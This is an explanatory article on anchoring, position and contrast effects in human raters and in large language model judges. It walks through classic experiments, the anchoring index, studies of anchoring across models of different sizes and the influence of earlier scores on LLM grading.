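# Anchoring, ordering and contrast effects in large language model judgments

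## How context can move a judgment, in people and in language models

Anchoring, ordering and contrast effects are shifts in judgment caused by the context in which something is judged. People who have just considered a large number tend to give higher estimates of an unrelated quantity. An examiner who has just marked an excellent essay may mark the next one too low or too high. Psychologists have measured such shifts in people for more than half a century, and researchers have more recently looked for them in large language models.

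The question matters in practice because companies and laboratories now use these models for much of their grading. An LLM judge is a language model that scores, accepts, rejects or compares texts produced by people or by other models. If its verdict depends on a stray number in the prompt or on which of two texts came first, it partly reflects how the prompt was written, not just the texts being judged.

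### From prompt to score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the whole prompt (the instructions, the grading rubric, the essay and anything else that happens to be there) it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula then turns logits into probabilities. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, write it out for a judge whose possible ratings are each a single token. If z_k is the logit of rating k at the end of the prompt, the probability of that rating is

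P(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the permitted ratings. The probabilities add up to 1, so only the differences between logits count.

This formula does not separate the essay from the rest of the prompt. The model passes the text through a stack of layers, and at each layer the representation of one position can take in information from earlier positions. The logits come from the final layer's representation of the last position. A number on the first line, or an essay graded earlier in the same conversation, therefore enters the same computation as the essay being graded. This is an in-context mechanism, meaning that earlier text affects the output without changing the model's weights, the values set by training. Training can make the influence of an irrelevant line very small, but the architecture does not guarantee that it will be zero.

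Suppose a judge gives an essay a "3" with probability 0.52 and a "4" with probability 0.48. If an irrelevant line in the prompt raises the logit of "4" by 0.5 relative to that of "3", the probability of a "4" rises to 0.60. For a weaker essay, where the probability of a "4" started at 0.20, the same change raises it to 0.29.

How much of this a user sees depends on how the user extracts the score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compare taking the single most probable rating with averaging all the ratings weighted by their probabilities. For the first essay above, the most probable rating rises a full point, from 3 to 4, while the average rises only from 3.48 to 3.60. For the second essay, the most probable rating stays at 3 and only the average changes, from 3.20 to 3.29. An experiment that records only the top rating can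 therefore exaggerate a small shift when two ratings are almost equally probable, and miss a shift of the same size when they are not. The problem is worse for yes/no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of all the tokens that mean "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" tokens. A single sampled verdict reduces that figure to a yes or a no, which loses most of the information about how close the decision was.

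A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer, which produces a post-trained model. All the judges in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues were post-trained. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think human biases probably enter at both stages, through the human-written data and through human instructions and feedback. They give this as a reason for their tests but do not test it. The possibility is still a good reason to look at the human effects first.

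### The wheel of fortune

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants. According to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, they had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65.

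This procedure is the compare-then-estimate test, and much of the work on language models copies it. An anchor is a number that is present before the judge (human or machine) gives its own estimate. Anchoring is a shift of the estimate toward an anchor that gives no good reason for the shift. An appraiser who moves toward a recent sale price is not anchoring in this sense, because the price is evidence. A wheel of fortune is useful in the test because everybody in the room can see that its number has nothing to do with the United Nations.

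Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by proposing that people start from the number at hand and adjust in the right direction, but not far enough. On this account, people can also generate the starting point themselves, and a second experiment supported this. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8, and the other saw the same factors from 8 down to 1. Students who multiply the first few terms and extrapolate will start from a lower number in the first case than in the second. The median estimates were 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The order of the factors produced the anchor here, so anchoring and ordering effects cannot always be separated cleanly.

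To compare anchoring across questions one needs a measure, and the usual one is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate under the high anchor − median estimate under the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no pull, and an index of 1 means the estimates lie as far apart as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical human value at around 0.4 to 0.6.

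The index depends on where the experimenter sets the anchors. *Ok Google*, a study that ran psychology experiments with users of virtual assistants, gives anchors of 100 and 50,000 for a question from the classic materials about the number of babies born each day in the United States. If the high anchor raises the median estimate by 5,000 babies, the index is 0.10. If the anchors were only 10,000 apart, the same increase would give an index of 0.50. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) dealt with this by asking a separate group for estimates without any anchor, then placing the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers. An index based on anchors chosen differently is hard to compare with theirs.

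When Huang and colleagues apply the index to models, they take its absolute value, because some models moved away from the anchor on a few questions and negative values would have cancelled positive ones in the average. This makes every nonzero value positive, so movement away from the anchor counts as anchoring, and so does random scatter around zero.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds that anchors have a large pooled effect on people's judgments (0.825 standard deviations), which remains large after correction for publication bias. The effect is reduced or even absent when the anchor is a random number, so a language model that ignores a random number is not obviously less biased than a person. The effect is also reduced or absent when the anchor is present but people aren't asked to compare anything with it. It is weaker when people have an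 incentive to be accurate, whereas Tversky and Kahneman had reported that payoffs made no difference.

### First, last and next in line

People can give extra weight to what comes first, which is called primacy, or to what comes last, which is called recency. Gardiner (2004) found primacy within single essays. Raters who met many errors in the first half rarely revised their impression when the writing improved, and errors generally counted against a writer more when they came early than when they came late. In the same research, however, raters judging portfolios of several pieces suspended their first impressions and averaged the pieces rather accurately. As an example of recency, Tversky and Kahneman describe a driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks accidents are more likely.

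When a judge chooses among options, the corresponding fault is position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list rather than its content. The bias can favour the first place, the last, or any other.

When judges rate items one after another, their ratings can shift away from the value or quality of the items they saw earlier. This shift is called contrast. In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) showed 61 clinicians videos of first-year doctors at work, in varied orders. A good performance received a mean score of 5.01 when it followed a poor one and 4.36 when it was shown first. The score for a borderline performance fell from 3.55 to 2.96 when it followed a good one. The clinicians' written comments became warmer or colder along with the scores, which suggests that their impressions had changed, not just their use of the scale.

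Assimilation is the opposite effect, in which a judgment moves toward the value or quality of what came earlier. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) found it in a high-stakes English examination in China, where 88 trained raters gave 146,727 scores on a 20-point scale. An essay would be expected to score 1.788 points higher if its rater had just given nine high scores in a row than if none of the last nine scores had been high. Runs of nine are very rare. The difference between having four recent high scores and having one, a more ordinary case, was about 0.6 points. The effect varied greatly between raters, and seven of the 88 showed no clear effect.

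*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* suggests that the situation determines whether raters show contrast or assimilation. The older experiments, which mostly found contrast, gave inexperienced raters a few items of plainly different quality, while professional raters work through long runs of similar essays half automatically. This explanation is plausible but not settled, since another study of operational scores found contrast using similar methods. There is also no reason to expect the effect to have one fixed direction in language models.

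The examination study used the rater's own recent scores as its predictor, so its results don't show whether the earlier essays or the rater's verdicts on them influenced the next score. A serial effect is the influence of a judge's earlier verdicts on its next verdict within one session. In the video experiment, the researchers set the quality of the earlier performances, so quality is the likelier cause there, although the clinicians also scored each video as they went.

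### Changing one thing at a time

In all these studies, on people and on models, researchers keep the item fixed, change only a feature that should not matter, and check whether the judgment changes. Malberg and colleagues do this with pairs of prompts. In one pair, a marketing manager must choose what percentage of a resource to spend on promoting a new service, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The control prompt asks only for the percentage. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The prompts are otherwise identical, so if the answers differ systematically over many such pairs, the added question is the cause.

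"Systematically" is important here, because a model can disagree with itself when nothing has changed. Most systems draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. Wang and colleagues measured the spread for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. When it scored single answers from 1 to 9 without explaining itself, the standard deviation averaged about 0.8 of a point on one of their two test sets. When it wrote a short explanation first, the figure fell to about 0.3. (The lower figure is the spread after one fixed explanation; a fresh explanation could have led elsewhere.)

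Random variation can easily be mistaken for bias. A judge that prefers text A to text B in 90% of runs will give different verdicts on two runs of the identical prompt 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If an experimenter swaps the order of the two texts between runs and the verdict changes in 18% of cases, the result is no evidence of an order effect.

A bias shifts the whole distribution of answers. Averaging over more runs reduces the random error but not the bias, which is why Tversky and Kahneman could call the errors they studied "systematic and predictable". Detecting a shift requires comparing two distributions. Huang and colleagues asked most of their models each anchored question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They discarded the most extreme answers and ran a t-test, which estimates how likely a gap at least that large would be if the anchor had no effect.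 They count a question as anchored only if the result is statistically significant and the index exceeds 0.4. The second condition is sensible because, with a hundred runs, even a trivial shift can reach significance. It is also strict, since the wheel-of-fortune experiment, with an index of 0.36, would not meet it.

Malberg and colleagues instead ask each version of a prompt once, but they write a thousand pairs of prompts for each bias, across 200 management scenarios. Running one question many times reliably shows how the model responds to that question. A claim about models in general also needs many different questions, to test whether the effect persists when the subject and wording change.

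### One essay, three effects

Take a middling essay that deserves 12 points out of 20, and an LLM judge that has to grade it.

Suppose a judge grades the same essay under two prompts, one headed "Candidate 4" and the other "Candidate 19". If the grade is reliably higher under 19, the judge's estimate has moved toward a number unrelated to the quality of the writing, which is called anchoring. If the judge is asked to pick the best of five essays, and this essay wins more often when it is listed first than when it is listed last, that is position bias. The judge could also grade a series of essays in one conversation, with either a brilliant essay or a dreadful one just before this one. A higher grade after the brilliant essay than after the dreadful one is assimilation, and a lower grade is contrast.

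These effects are easy to confuse in practice. Moving our essay from first place to last also changes which essays come before it, so contrast with a brilliant essay can look like position bias unless the experimenter also rotates the other four. If the conversation still shows that the brilliant essay received 18 out of 20, that number could act as an anchor. A higher grade for our essay might then come from the quality of the earlier text, the earlier verdict, or the number alone. To separate these causes, an experimenter can hide the score and keep the brilliant essay, keep the score but attach it to a weaker essay, or put the number 18 somewhere in the prompt where it isn't a grade.

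## How a number in the prompt pulls an estimate

Most experiments on anchoring in language models follow one of two designs. In the compare-then-estimate test, which copies the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the model first compares the answer with the anchor and then estimates it. In the irrelevant-number test, an unrelated number comes before the question, and the model doesn't have to use it.

Huang and colleagues run both tests. In the first, they ask "How many fjords are there in Norway?", add "Is it higher or lower than 2500?" and tell the model to reply with one word. With that exchange still in the conversation, they ask the question again without the comparison, and the model gives a number. The irrelevant-number test uses a single message, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114. What is the weight of a pelican (kg)?" In both tests, they tell the model to give its estimate as a bare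 number and not to refuse, so it cannot answer that it has no idea.

The two designs put different pressures on the model. A reply of "Lower" commits it to an estimate below 2,500, and the question itself implies that 2,500 is worth considering. A number from a slot machine doesn't imply this, because it clearly has nothing to do with pelicans.

Huang and colleagues' two tests also use different baselines. They ask every compare-then-estimate question once with a high anchor and once with a low one, so the two prompts differ only in the number. Their irrelevant-number test compares a prompt that mentions the slot machine with one that doesn't, so a difference in the answers could come from the number or just from the presence of an odd sentence. Comparing two slot-machine prompts with different numbers would separate these explanations.

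Experiments of this kind go back at least to 2022, when Jones and Steinhardt published *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*. They altered existing prompts for models that write code and text, using patterns known from human biases, and looked for the resulting errors. According to Huang and colleagues, their main measure was the drop in accuracy on the task, which shows that misleading context does harm but not how far an answer moves toward a particular number. Later studies measured that movement, some in narrow settings such as financial predictions (Nguyen, 2024) and simulated price negotiations (Takenami and colleagues, 2025). Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models hints in the form of facts and expert opinions and found that the answers were sensitive to them. Because all of these hints could be read as information,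 the results are hard to compare with those from experiments where the number comes from a slot machine.

### A hundred questions, eleven models

Huang and colleagues' question set, SynAnchors, has 60 questions for the compare-then-estimate test and 40 for the irrelevant-number test. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers), drafted them from examples written by people. Human annotators then filtered the drafts and looked up the true values. The researchers wanted questions that models were unlikely to have memorised, so one asks how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter rather than how tall it is. This choice makes anchoring easier to detect, but it also means the results probably overstate how often anchoring occurs on ordinary questions.

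One compare-then-estimate question asks how much water the world's avocado growers use in a year. The true value is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. The anchors are 7.2 billion apart, so the median estimates must differ by more than 2.88 billion for the anchoring index to pass the threshold of 0.4.

The irrelevant-number test has no pair of anchors, and so no index. Huang and colleagues instead pair 100 answers given after the irrelevant number with 100 given without it, and calculate a relative error:

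relative error = mean of |answer with number − answer without number| / answer without number

A question counts as anchored if a paired t-test gives a significant difference and the relative error exceeds 0.2. If the index or relative error on a single question is above 1, it is counted as 1 in the averages. The table shows the results from the March 2026 version of the study.

| Model | Questions anchored (both tests) | Questions anchored (compare-then-estimate) | Anchoring index (compare-then-estimate) | Questions anchored (irrelevant number) | Relative error (irrelevant number) |
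|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.5% | 50.0% | 0.500 | 61.1% | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 57.1% | 47.7% | 0.618 | 67.5% | 0.623 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 46.3% | 58.6% | 0.590 | 36.8% | 0.299 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.0% | 43.3% | 0.463 | 35.0% | 0.233 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.1% | 63.0% | 0.606 | 34.2% | 0.230 |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 42.4% | 38.5% | 0.389 | 45.0% | 0.332 |
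| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.7% | 38.3% | 0.394 | 29.0% | 0.270 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% | 48.3% | 0.475 | 20.0% | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 36.7% | 0.340 | 12.8% | 0.114 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (reasoning) | 22.0% | 33.3% | 0.321 | 5.0% | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 25.0% | 31.7% | 0.278 | 15.0% | 0.112 |

The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the weights set by training. Larger models generally show less anchoring, and the two reasoning models have the lowest totals. The trend with size is clearer for irrelevant numbers than in the compare-then-estimate test, where Mistral-7B shows more anchoring than either of the tiny models, and GPT-4o-mini shows more than Llama-3.1-8B.

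The advantage of the reasoning models is smaller than the ranking suggests. In the compare-then-estimate test, DeepSeek-R1 shows anchoring on 19 of 60 questions (31.7%) and GPT-4o on 22 (36.7%). With irrelevant numbers, DeepSeek-R1 shows anchoring on six questions and GPT-4o on five. Differences of this size could easily disappear with another set of questions. Huang and colleagues could afford only 30 samples per question for Qwen3-235B in the compare-then-estimate test, so that result is noisier than the others.

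Some of the small models' figures are based on very few questions, because Huang and colleagues dropped a question when it yielded fewer than 30 usable answers per group. The percentages for Qwen2.5-0.5B are consistent with each other only if they kept two of the 60 compare-then-estimate questions, so its 50% would be one question out of two. By the same arithmetic, they kept fewer than half of the 60 for Phi-3.5-mini and fewer than half for Falcon3-7B.

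Five of the eleven models have an index below the human range of 0.4 to 0.6, four are inside it and two are slightly above it. Huang and colleagues conclude that most models are anchored at least as strongly as people, but this is true of only six of the eleven. The comparison is also loose, because Jacowitz and Kahneman based their anchors on what people guessed without any anchor, while the SynAnchors anchors lie between half and twice the true value. If a model's own guess is far from the truth, both anchors can be on the same side of that guess, which doesn't happen with anchors chosen by the human method.

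### How much of this could be noise?

The published index is an absolute value, so a model that scored +0.3 on half of the questions and −0.3 on the other half would average 0.3, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, even though the anchors did not pull its estimates in a consistent direction. Huang and colleagues saw few such reversals, so the signed averages are probably not much lower than the published ones. The signed values would still have been more informative, but readers cannot recover them from the table.

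Random variation also raises an absolute index, but only slightly when each median is taken from a hundred answers. Suppose a model ignores the anchors in the avocado question, and its answers have a standard deviation of 3 billion cubic metres. The two medians will typically differ by about 0.4 billion, which gives an index of 0.06, too small to explain the values in the table.

The relative error is much more vulnerable to random variation, because it takes the absolute difference within each pair of answers before averaging. Suppose a model's answers to the pelican question have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, with or without the slot machine. Two independent answers will then differ by about 23% on average, which is above the threshold of 0.2 even though the number has had no effect. Huang and colleagues discard the most extreme answers, which lowers the figure but cannot bring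 it to zero.

The relative error also ignores direction. Before the question about how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks (about 15 centimetres), the prompt includes a sentence about 514 notifications on a phone. If a model's estimate fell from 15 to 10 after this sentence, the relative error would be 0.33 and the question could count as anchored, even though the estimate had moved away from 514.

The claim that irrelevant numbers matter therefore depends on the significance test. Even when the numbers have no effect, a test at the 5% level flags about two questions in 40. Qwen3-235B shows anchoring on two of its 40 questions, so the study gives no good evidence that irrelevant numbers affect this model.

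The real false-positive rate may be well above 5%. Huang and colleagues remove the largest 15% and the smallest 15% of the answers before they compute their statistics. If they then ran an ordinary t-test on the remaining answers, it would underestimate the spread, and the false-positive rate would be roughly 21% for normally distributed answers. This matters little in the compare-then-estimate test, since noise alone rarely produces an index above 0.4. In the irrelevant-number test, the second condition protects much less against false positives when answers vary widely. The rates of 61% and 68% for the two smallest models are too high for noise to explain, but the rates of 13% to 20% for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini are much less reliable.

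Some of the questions also have no correct answer, which makes it difficult to say that an anchor has distorted the model's answer. One SynAnchors question, for example, asks how much the model would be willing to pay for a cinema ticket and gives the "true value" as $15.50. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wanted to reuse the 60 compare-then-estimate questions and found only 36 suitable. Of the other 24, 19 had no factual answer, three had ambiguous units or quantities, and two had clearly questionable true values.

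### Confidence and the age of Gandhi

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, avoided sampling noise by reading the models' probabilities directly, and also checked the direction of the shift. They tested three versions each of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a "distilled" version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The distilled Qwen came from a variant specialised in mathematics, so its starting point differed from that of the other two. The 50 questions came from a collection of anchoring experiments on people.

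One of the questions is "What was the age of Mahatma Gandhi when he died?" The control prompt contains only this question. The low-anchor prompt first states that a slot machine stopped on 64, and the high-anchor prompt first states that it stopped on 79. This lets researchers compare the effects of the two anchors with each other as well as with the control.

The model doesn't write an answer. For each prompt, Owusu and Feldman calculate how probable it finds nine candidate answers: 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79. They average the log-probability over the tokens of each candidate, so that longer numbers are not at a disadvantage, and convert the results into probabilities that add up to 1. They then measure the shift between the control and an anchored prompt by the total variation distance:

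shift = ½ Σ |P(candidate, control) − P(candidate, anchored)|

This is the share of probability that moved from some candidates to others. A value of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the two distributions don't overlap.

In an invented example, a model with no anchor gives 78, the correct age, a probability of 0.40 and 79 a probability of 0.15, with the rest spread evenly over the other seven candidates. If the slot machine showing 79 moves 0.15 of the probability from 78 to 79, the shift is 0.15 and 79 becomes the most probable answer, but the average estimate rises by less than two months. If the slot machine showing 64 moves the same amount from 78 to 64, the shift is again 0.15, but the average estimate falls by 2.1 years and 78 remains the most probable answer.

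The measure therefore doesn't reflect how far an estimate moves. Owusu and Feldman checked whether larger shifts go with larger movements and found a correlation of 0.63. They also found that 82.5% of the changes in the average estimate were toward the anchor, compared with the 50% expected from random movement. This is better evidence of anchoring than a relative error without a direction, but it doesn't show why the estimate moved. Both anchors in the Gandhi example are also among the candidates, so a model that tended to repeat a recent number would produce the same result.

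The study's main finding is that higher confidence goes with a smaller shift in the estimate, where confidence is the probability of the most likely candidate when there is no anchor. Across 600 observations (50 questions, two anchors, six models), the shift is about 0.04 smaller for each one-standard-deviation increase in confidence. This association remains when the statistical model allows for differences between models and between questions.

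Accuracy is the distance between the model's average estimate and the truth, again without an anchor. It has no detectable effect on the shift once the regression includes confidence. On this evidence, a model that confidently gave the wrong age for Gandhi would resist the slot machine's anchor as well as one that confidently gave the right age. Of the six models analyzed separately, only the instruction-trained Qwen model shifted more when its errors were larger. The core findings held when Owusu and Feldman extended the set to 99 questions.

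Part of the link between confidence and resistance to anchors follows from how models turn logits into probabilities. The same change in logits moves a lopsided distribution less than an even one. A change that raises an answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.62 would raise it only from 0.05 to 0.08 if the model had given the alternative a probability of 0.95. A small shift in a confident model therefore doesn't prove that the model processed the anchor any differently. Confidence is still a useful warning sign in practice, since users see probabilities and answers rather than logits.

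The role of post-training is less clear than the paper's title suggests. When Owusu and Feldman pool the models, confidence hardly predicts resistance in the base models (the coefficient is −0.012, not significantly different from zero), and it predicts resistance significantly better in the instruction-trained and distilled ones. When they analyse each model separately, the coefficient for Llama barely changes with instruction training, from −0.055 to −0.053, while for Qwen it goes from −0.023 to −0.084. Owusu and Feldman suggest that confidence is linked to resistance in the base models too, but that the same level of confidence means different things in different base models. If so, the evidence that post-training makes confidence a better predictor within a given model comes mainly from Qwen.

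They also found that high anchors shift the distribution more than low ones. In the separate analyses, the difference is statistically significant in four of the six models. The direction of the shifts complicates this result:

| Model | Moved toward the low anchor | Moved toward the high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen, base | 92% | 96% |
| Llama, instruction-trained | 64% | 78% |
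| Qwen, instruction-trained | 50% | 86% |
| Llama, distilled | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen, distilled | 74% | 90% |

In the instruction-trained Qwen model, a low anchor from the slot machine moved the estimate up as often as down, which Owusu and Feldman describe as possible general instability. High anchors had the stronger pull in that model because only they moved the estimate in a reliable direction.

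The candidate lists may also contribute to the difference. In the Gandhi example, four of the nine candidates lie between 76 and 79, while the three lowest are spread from 64 to 70. The correct answer is also next to the high anchor. If a model assigns similar probabilities to 78 and 79, a small influence from the anchor can move a lot of probability between them. The paper acknowledges that its measure depends on the choice and spacing of the candidates. Testing the same questions with evenly spaced candidates would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

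*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) also measured log-probabilities in six open models and found mostly positive anchoring, again with large differences between models. It used alternative questions and anchors to reduce the chance that memorisation of the classic experiments explained the results, and calculated how much each field of the prompt, including the anchor, contributed to the change. Since the studies agree on the direction, the pull in small open models is unlikely to be an accident of one question set.

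### Larger and newer models

The 7B and 8B models in these experiments are far smaller than the systems companies now sell, and the commercial models in the SynAnchors table date from 2024. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a small pricing experiment with 20 runs for each anchoring condition, found large differences between commercial models. It reports an anchoring index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same answer in every run, whatever the anchor. This doesn't quite show that the anchor had no effect on them, because the underlying probabilities can change without changing the answer.

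Borjigin and colleagues (2026) built *AnchorBench*, which, as Jhang describes it, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varies how they enter the prompt. Without this separation, a single anchoring score can mix a model's response to a believable suggestion with its response to a meaningless number.

Jhang applies the same distinction to current models, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All 50 questions, 30 of which come from SynAnchors, have factual answers. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5. In the irrelevant condition, Jhang tells the model that the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator and asks whether the true value is higher or lower.

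Because the anchors are ratios of the true value, Jhang uses logarithms in the index:

log index = (ln high-anchor estimate − ln low-anchor estimate) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

The high anchor is always about 2.25 times the low one. For Qwen3-8B, an open model that Jhang ran with its reasoning turned off, the average index was about 0.95. Its typical estimate under the high anchor was therefore more than twice its estimate under the low anchor, so it nearly repeated the random numbers. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, the index was 0.04, or a difference of about 3% between the two estimates.

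Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol also had small average indices. Jhang formally tested Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b and found no significant anchoring toward the random numbers. With 50 questions, the test could have missed a small effect, and Jhang warns against reading the result as proof that there is none.

Jhang dropped the formal test of gpt-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because of a preliminary screening, which checked whether models already knew the true values. Any sensible system that knows the answer would ignore a random number, so the question can't measure its susceptibility to anchoring. Huang and colleagues had chosen questions that the models of the time were unlikely to know, but a low score on SynAnchors can now reflect better knowledge instead of better resistance.

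*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that the same model can appear immune to anchoring or almost completely anchored, depending on the questions. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of 0. On questions about invented quantities, about which the model could know nothing, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01. Telling the model that it was taking part in a study on anchoring did not reduce the pull. The anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity, and Bose accepts that using it could be rational.

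These results limit what we can infer about frontier models from the 7B and 8B experiments. The strength of the effect doesn't carry over. On Jhang's questions, Qwen3-8B moved almost the whole distance between the anchors, while gpt-oss-120b hardly moved. Model size may not explain all of this difference, because gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model and Qwen3-8B had its reasoning turned off. It is also uncertain whether high anchors would pull harder than low ones in frontier models, because that difference depends on the candidate lists and wasn't significant in two of the six small models.

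The link with confidence is the finding most likely to hold more generally. Bose's results fit it at the two extremes, since estimates did not move when the model had the answer and moved almost fully when it could have no information about it. Cases in which a model has some information, but not enough for high confidence, remain to be tested. Repeating Owusu and Feldman's analysis would require the probability of every candidate answer, which researchers can calculate for open models but often cannot obtain for commercial ones.

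The intermediate cases are especially important for LLM judges. An essay has no true grade that a model could have memorised, and several neighbouring grades may be almost equally probable. Small indices on factual questions are therefore weak evidence that a frontier judge will ignore a stray number. In practice, the prompt may include a number deliberately, such as an earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that such scores compromise the independence of the evaluation. However, an earlier score can also be good evidence, unlike a random number.

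## When following a suggested number is a bias and when it is reasonable

Moving toward a suggested number can be reasonable, because people rarely mention a number for no reason. If a friend asks whether an antique clock is worth more or less than £400, the figure probably comes from somewhere, perhaps a dealer's offer. The number is therefore evidence about the answer, and somebody who knows little about clocks should move toward it. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about people. It draws on research suggesting that people in everyday conversation can reasonably expect others to be cooperative and to say relevant things.

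The premise that people mention numbers for a reason holds in ordinary conversation, but it fails when the number comes from spinning a wheel of fortune. It is also doubtful for many of the prompts given to LLM judges, because software often assembles them and an old score may be there only because nobody removed it. The next step, treating a relevant number as evidence, is sound, but the evidence can be very weak. The conclusion that an estimate should move also doesn't specify how far.

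Lieder and colleagues also defend anchoring as a saving of effort. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and considers one small change at a time, usually keeping changes that make the estimate more plausible. With enough steps the starting point stops mattering, but every step takes time. The best number of steps n minimises

total cost = expected distance between the estimate after n steps and the true value + n × cost of one step

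The best n is small, so the final estimate stays too close to the anchor. In separate experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed two predictions of the model. People adjusted less when taking time carried a high penalty and more when errors did, whether they were given the anchor or produced it themselves.

This argument supports the decision to stop adjusting, but the estimate is still biased. The argument also applies poorly to a language model that answers with only a number. Such a model passes the prompt through the same layers whatever the anchor is, so it saves no computation by staying close to the anchor. The argument fits reasoning models better, since they can vary how much they write before answering.

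### How far an estimate should move

Even if suggested numbers are often evidence, a shift toward one would still indicate a bias if it persisted when the prompt said the number was random, or if it was larger than the number's reliability warranted. In Jhang's experiment, Qwen3-8B showed the first kind of shift, giving answers that nearly matched numbers the prompt had called random.

Suppose a judge's own reading of an essay suggests 12 marks out of 20, and the prompt says that an earlier examiner gave it 16. If the two make independent errors, and neither is systematically harsh or generous, the best weight for the earlier mark is

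weight = (judge's typical error)² / [(judge's typical error)² + (examiner's typical error)²]

where "typical error" means the standard deviation of the errors. If both have a typical error of 2 marks, the weight is 4/8, or 0.5, and the judge should award 14. If the examiner is careless and has a typical error of 4 marks, the weight falls to 4/20, or 0.2, and the right grade is 12.8. If the 16 came from a random-number generator, the weight is zero and the grade should stay at 12.

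A judge that awards 15 in all three cases has moved three quarters of the way towards the suggested mark. This is 1 mark too far when the suggestion comes from the careful examiner, 2.2 marks too far when it comes from the careless one, and 3 marks too far when it is random. Giving the suggestion a weight of 0.75 would be right only if the examiner's typical error were about 1.2 marks.

How much weight an earlier score deserves also depends on whether it shares the judge's errors. If the careless examiner's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's, the best weight for the examiner's score is zero. This matters when the earlier score comes from the same model as the judge or a closely related one.

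The example also shows why an anchoring index alone cannot establish whether following a suggested number is a bias. If the careful examiner's earlier marks were 8 and 16, the best grades would be 10 and 14. These grades give an index of 0.5, which is in the middle of the usual human range, even though following the earlier marks to this extent is correct here.

Users may still want the judge to ignore a reliable score. A school that asks for a second opinion usually plans to combine it with the first. If the judge would have given 12 on its own but gives 14 because it saw the first examiner's 16, and the school then averages 14 and 16, the first examiner's mark counts three times as much as the judge's own 12.

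### Earlier scores in the prompt

Systems that revise a text until it passes a quality check may keep the earlier score in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, an August 2026 paper by researchers at the communications company Infobip, examines how this affects the next verdict. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write one competent answer to each of 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models graded the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

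The prompt contained either no history, a note that the answer was a revision, or that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from 0 to 3.99, because an answer that had passed would not come back for revision. They obtained 185,271 valid verdicts.

Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower grades with the full block than with no history, and the eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no reliable change. Grades fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Measured in standard deviations, Claude's drop was smaller than GPT-4.1's (0.44 against 0.67) because Claude's grades varied more. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Code review was much less affected than the other kinds of task.

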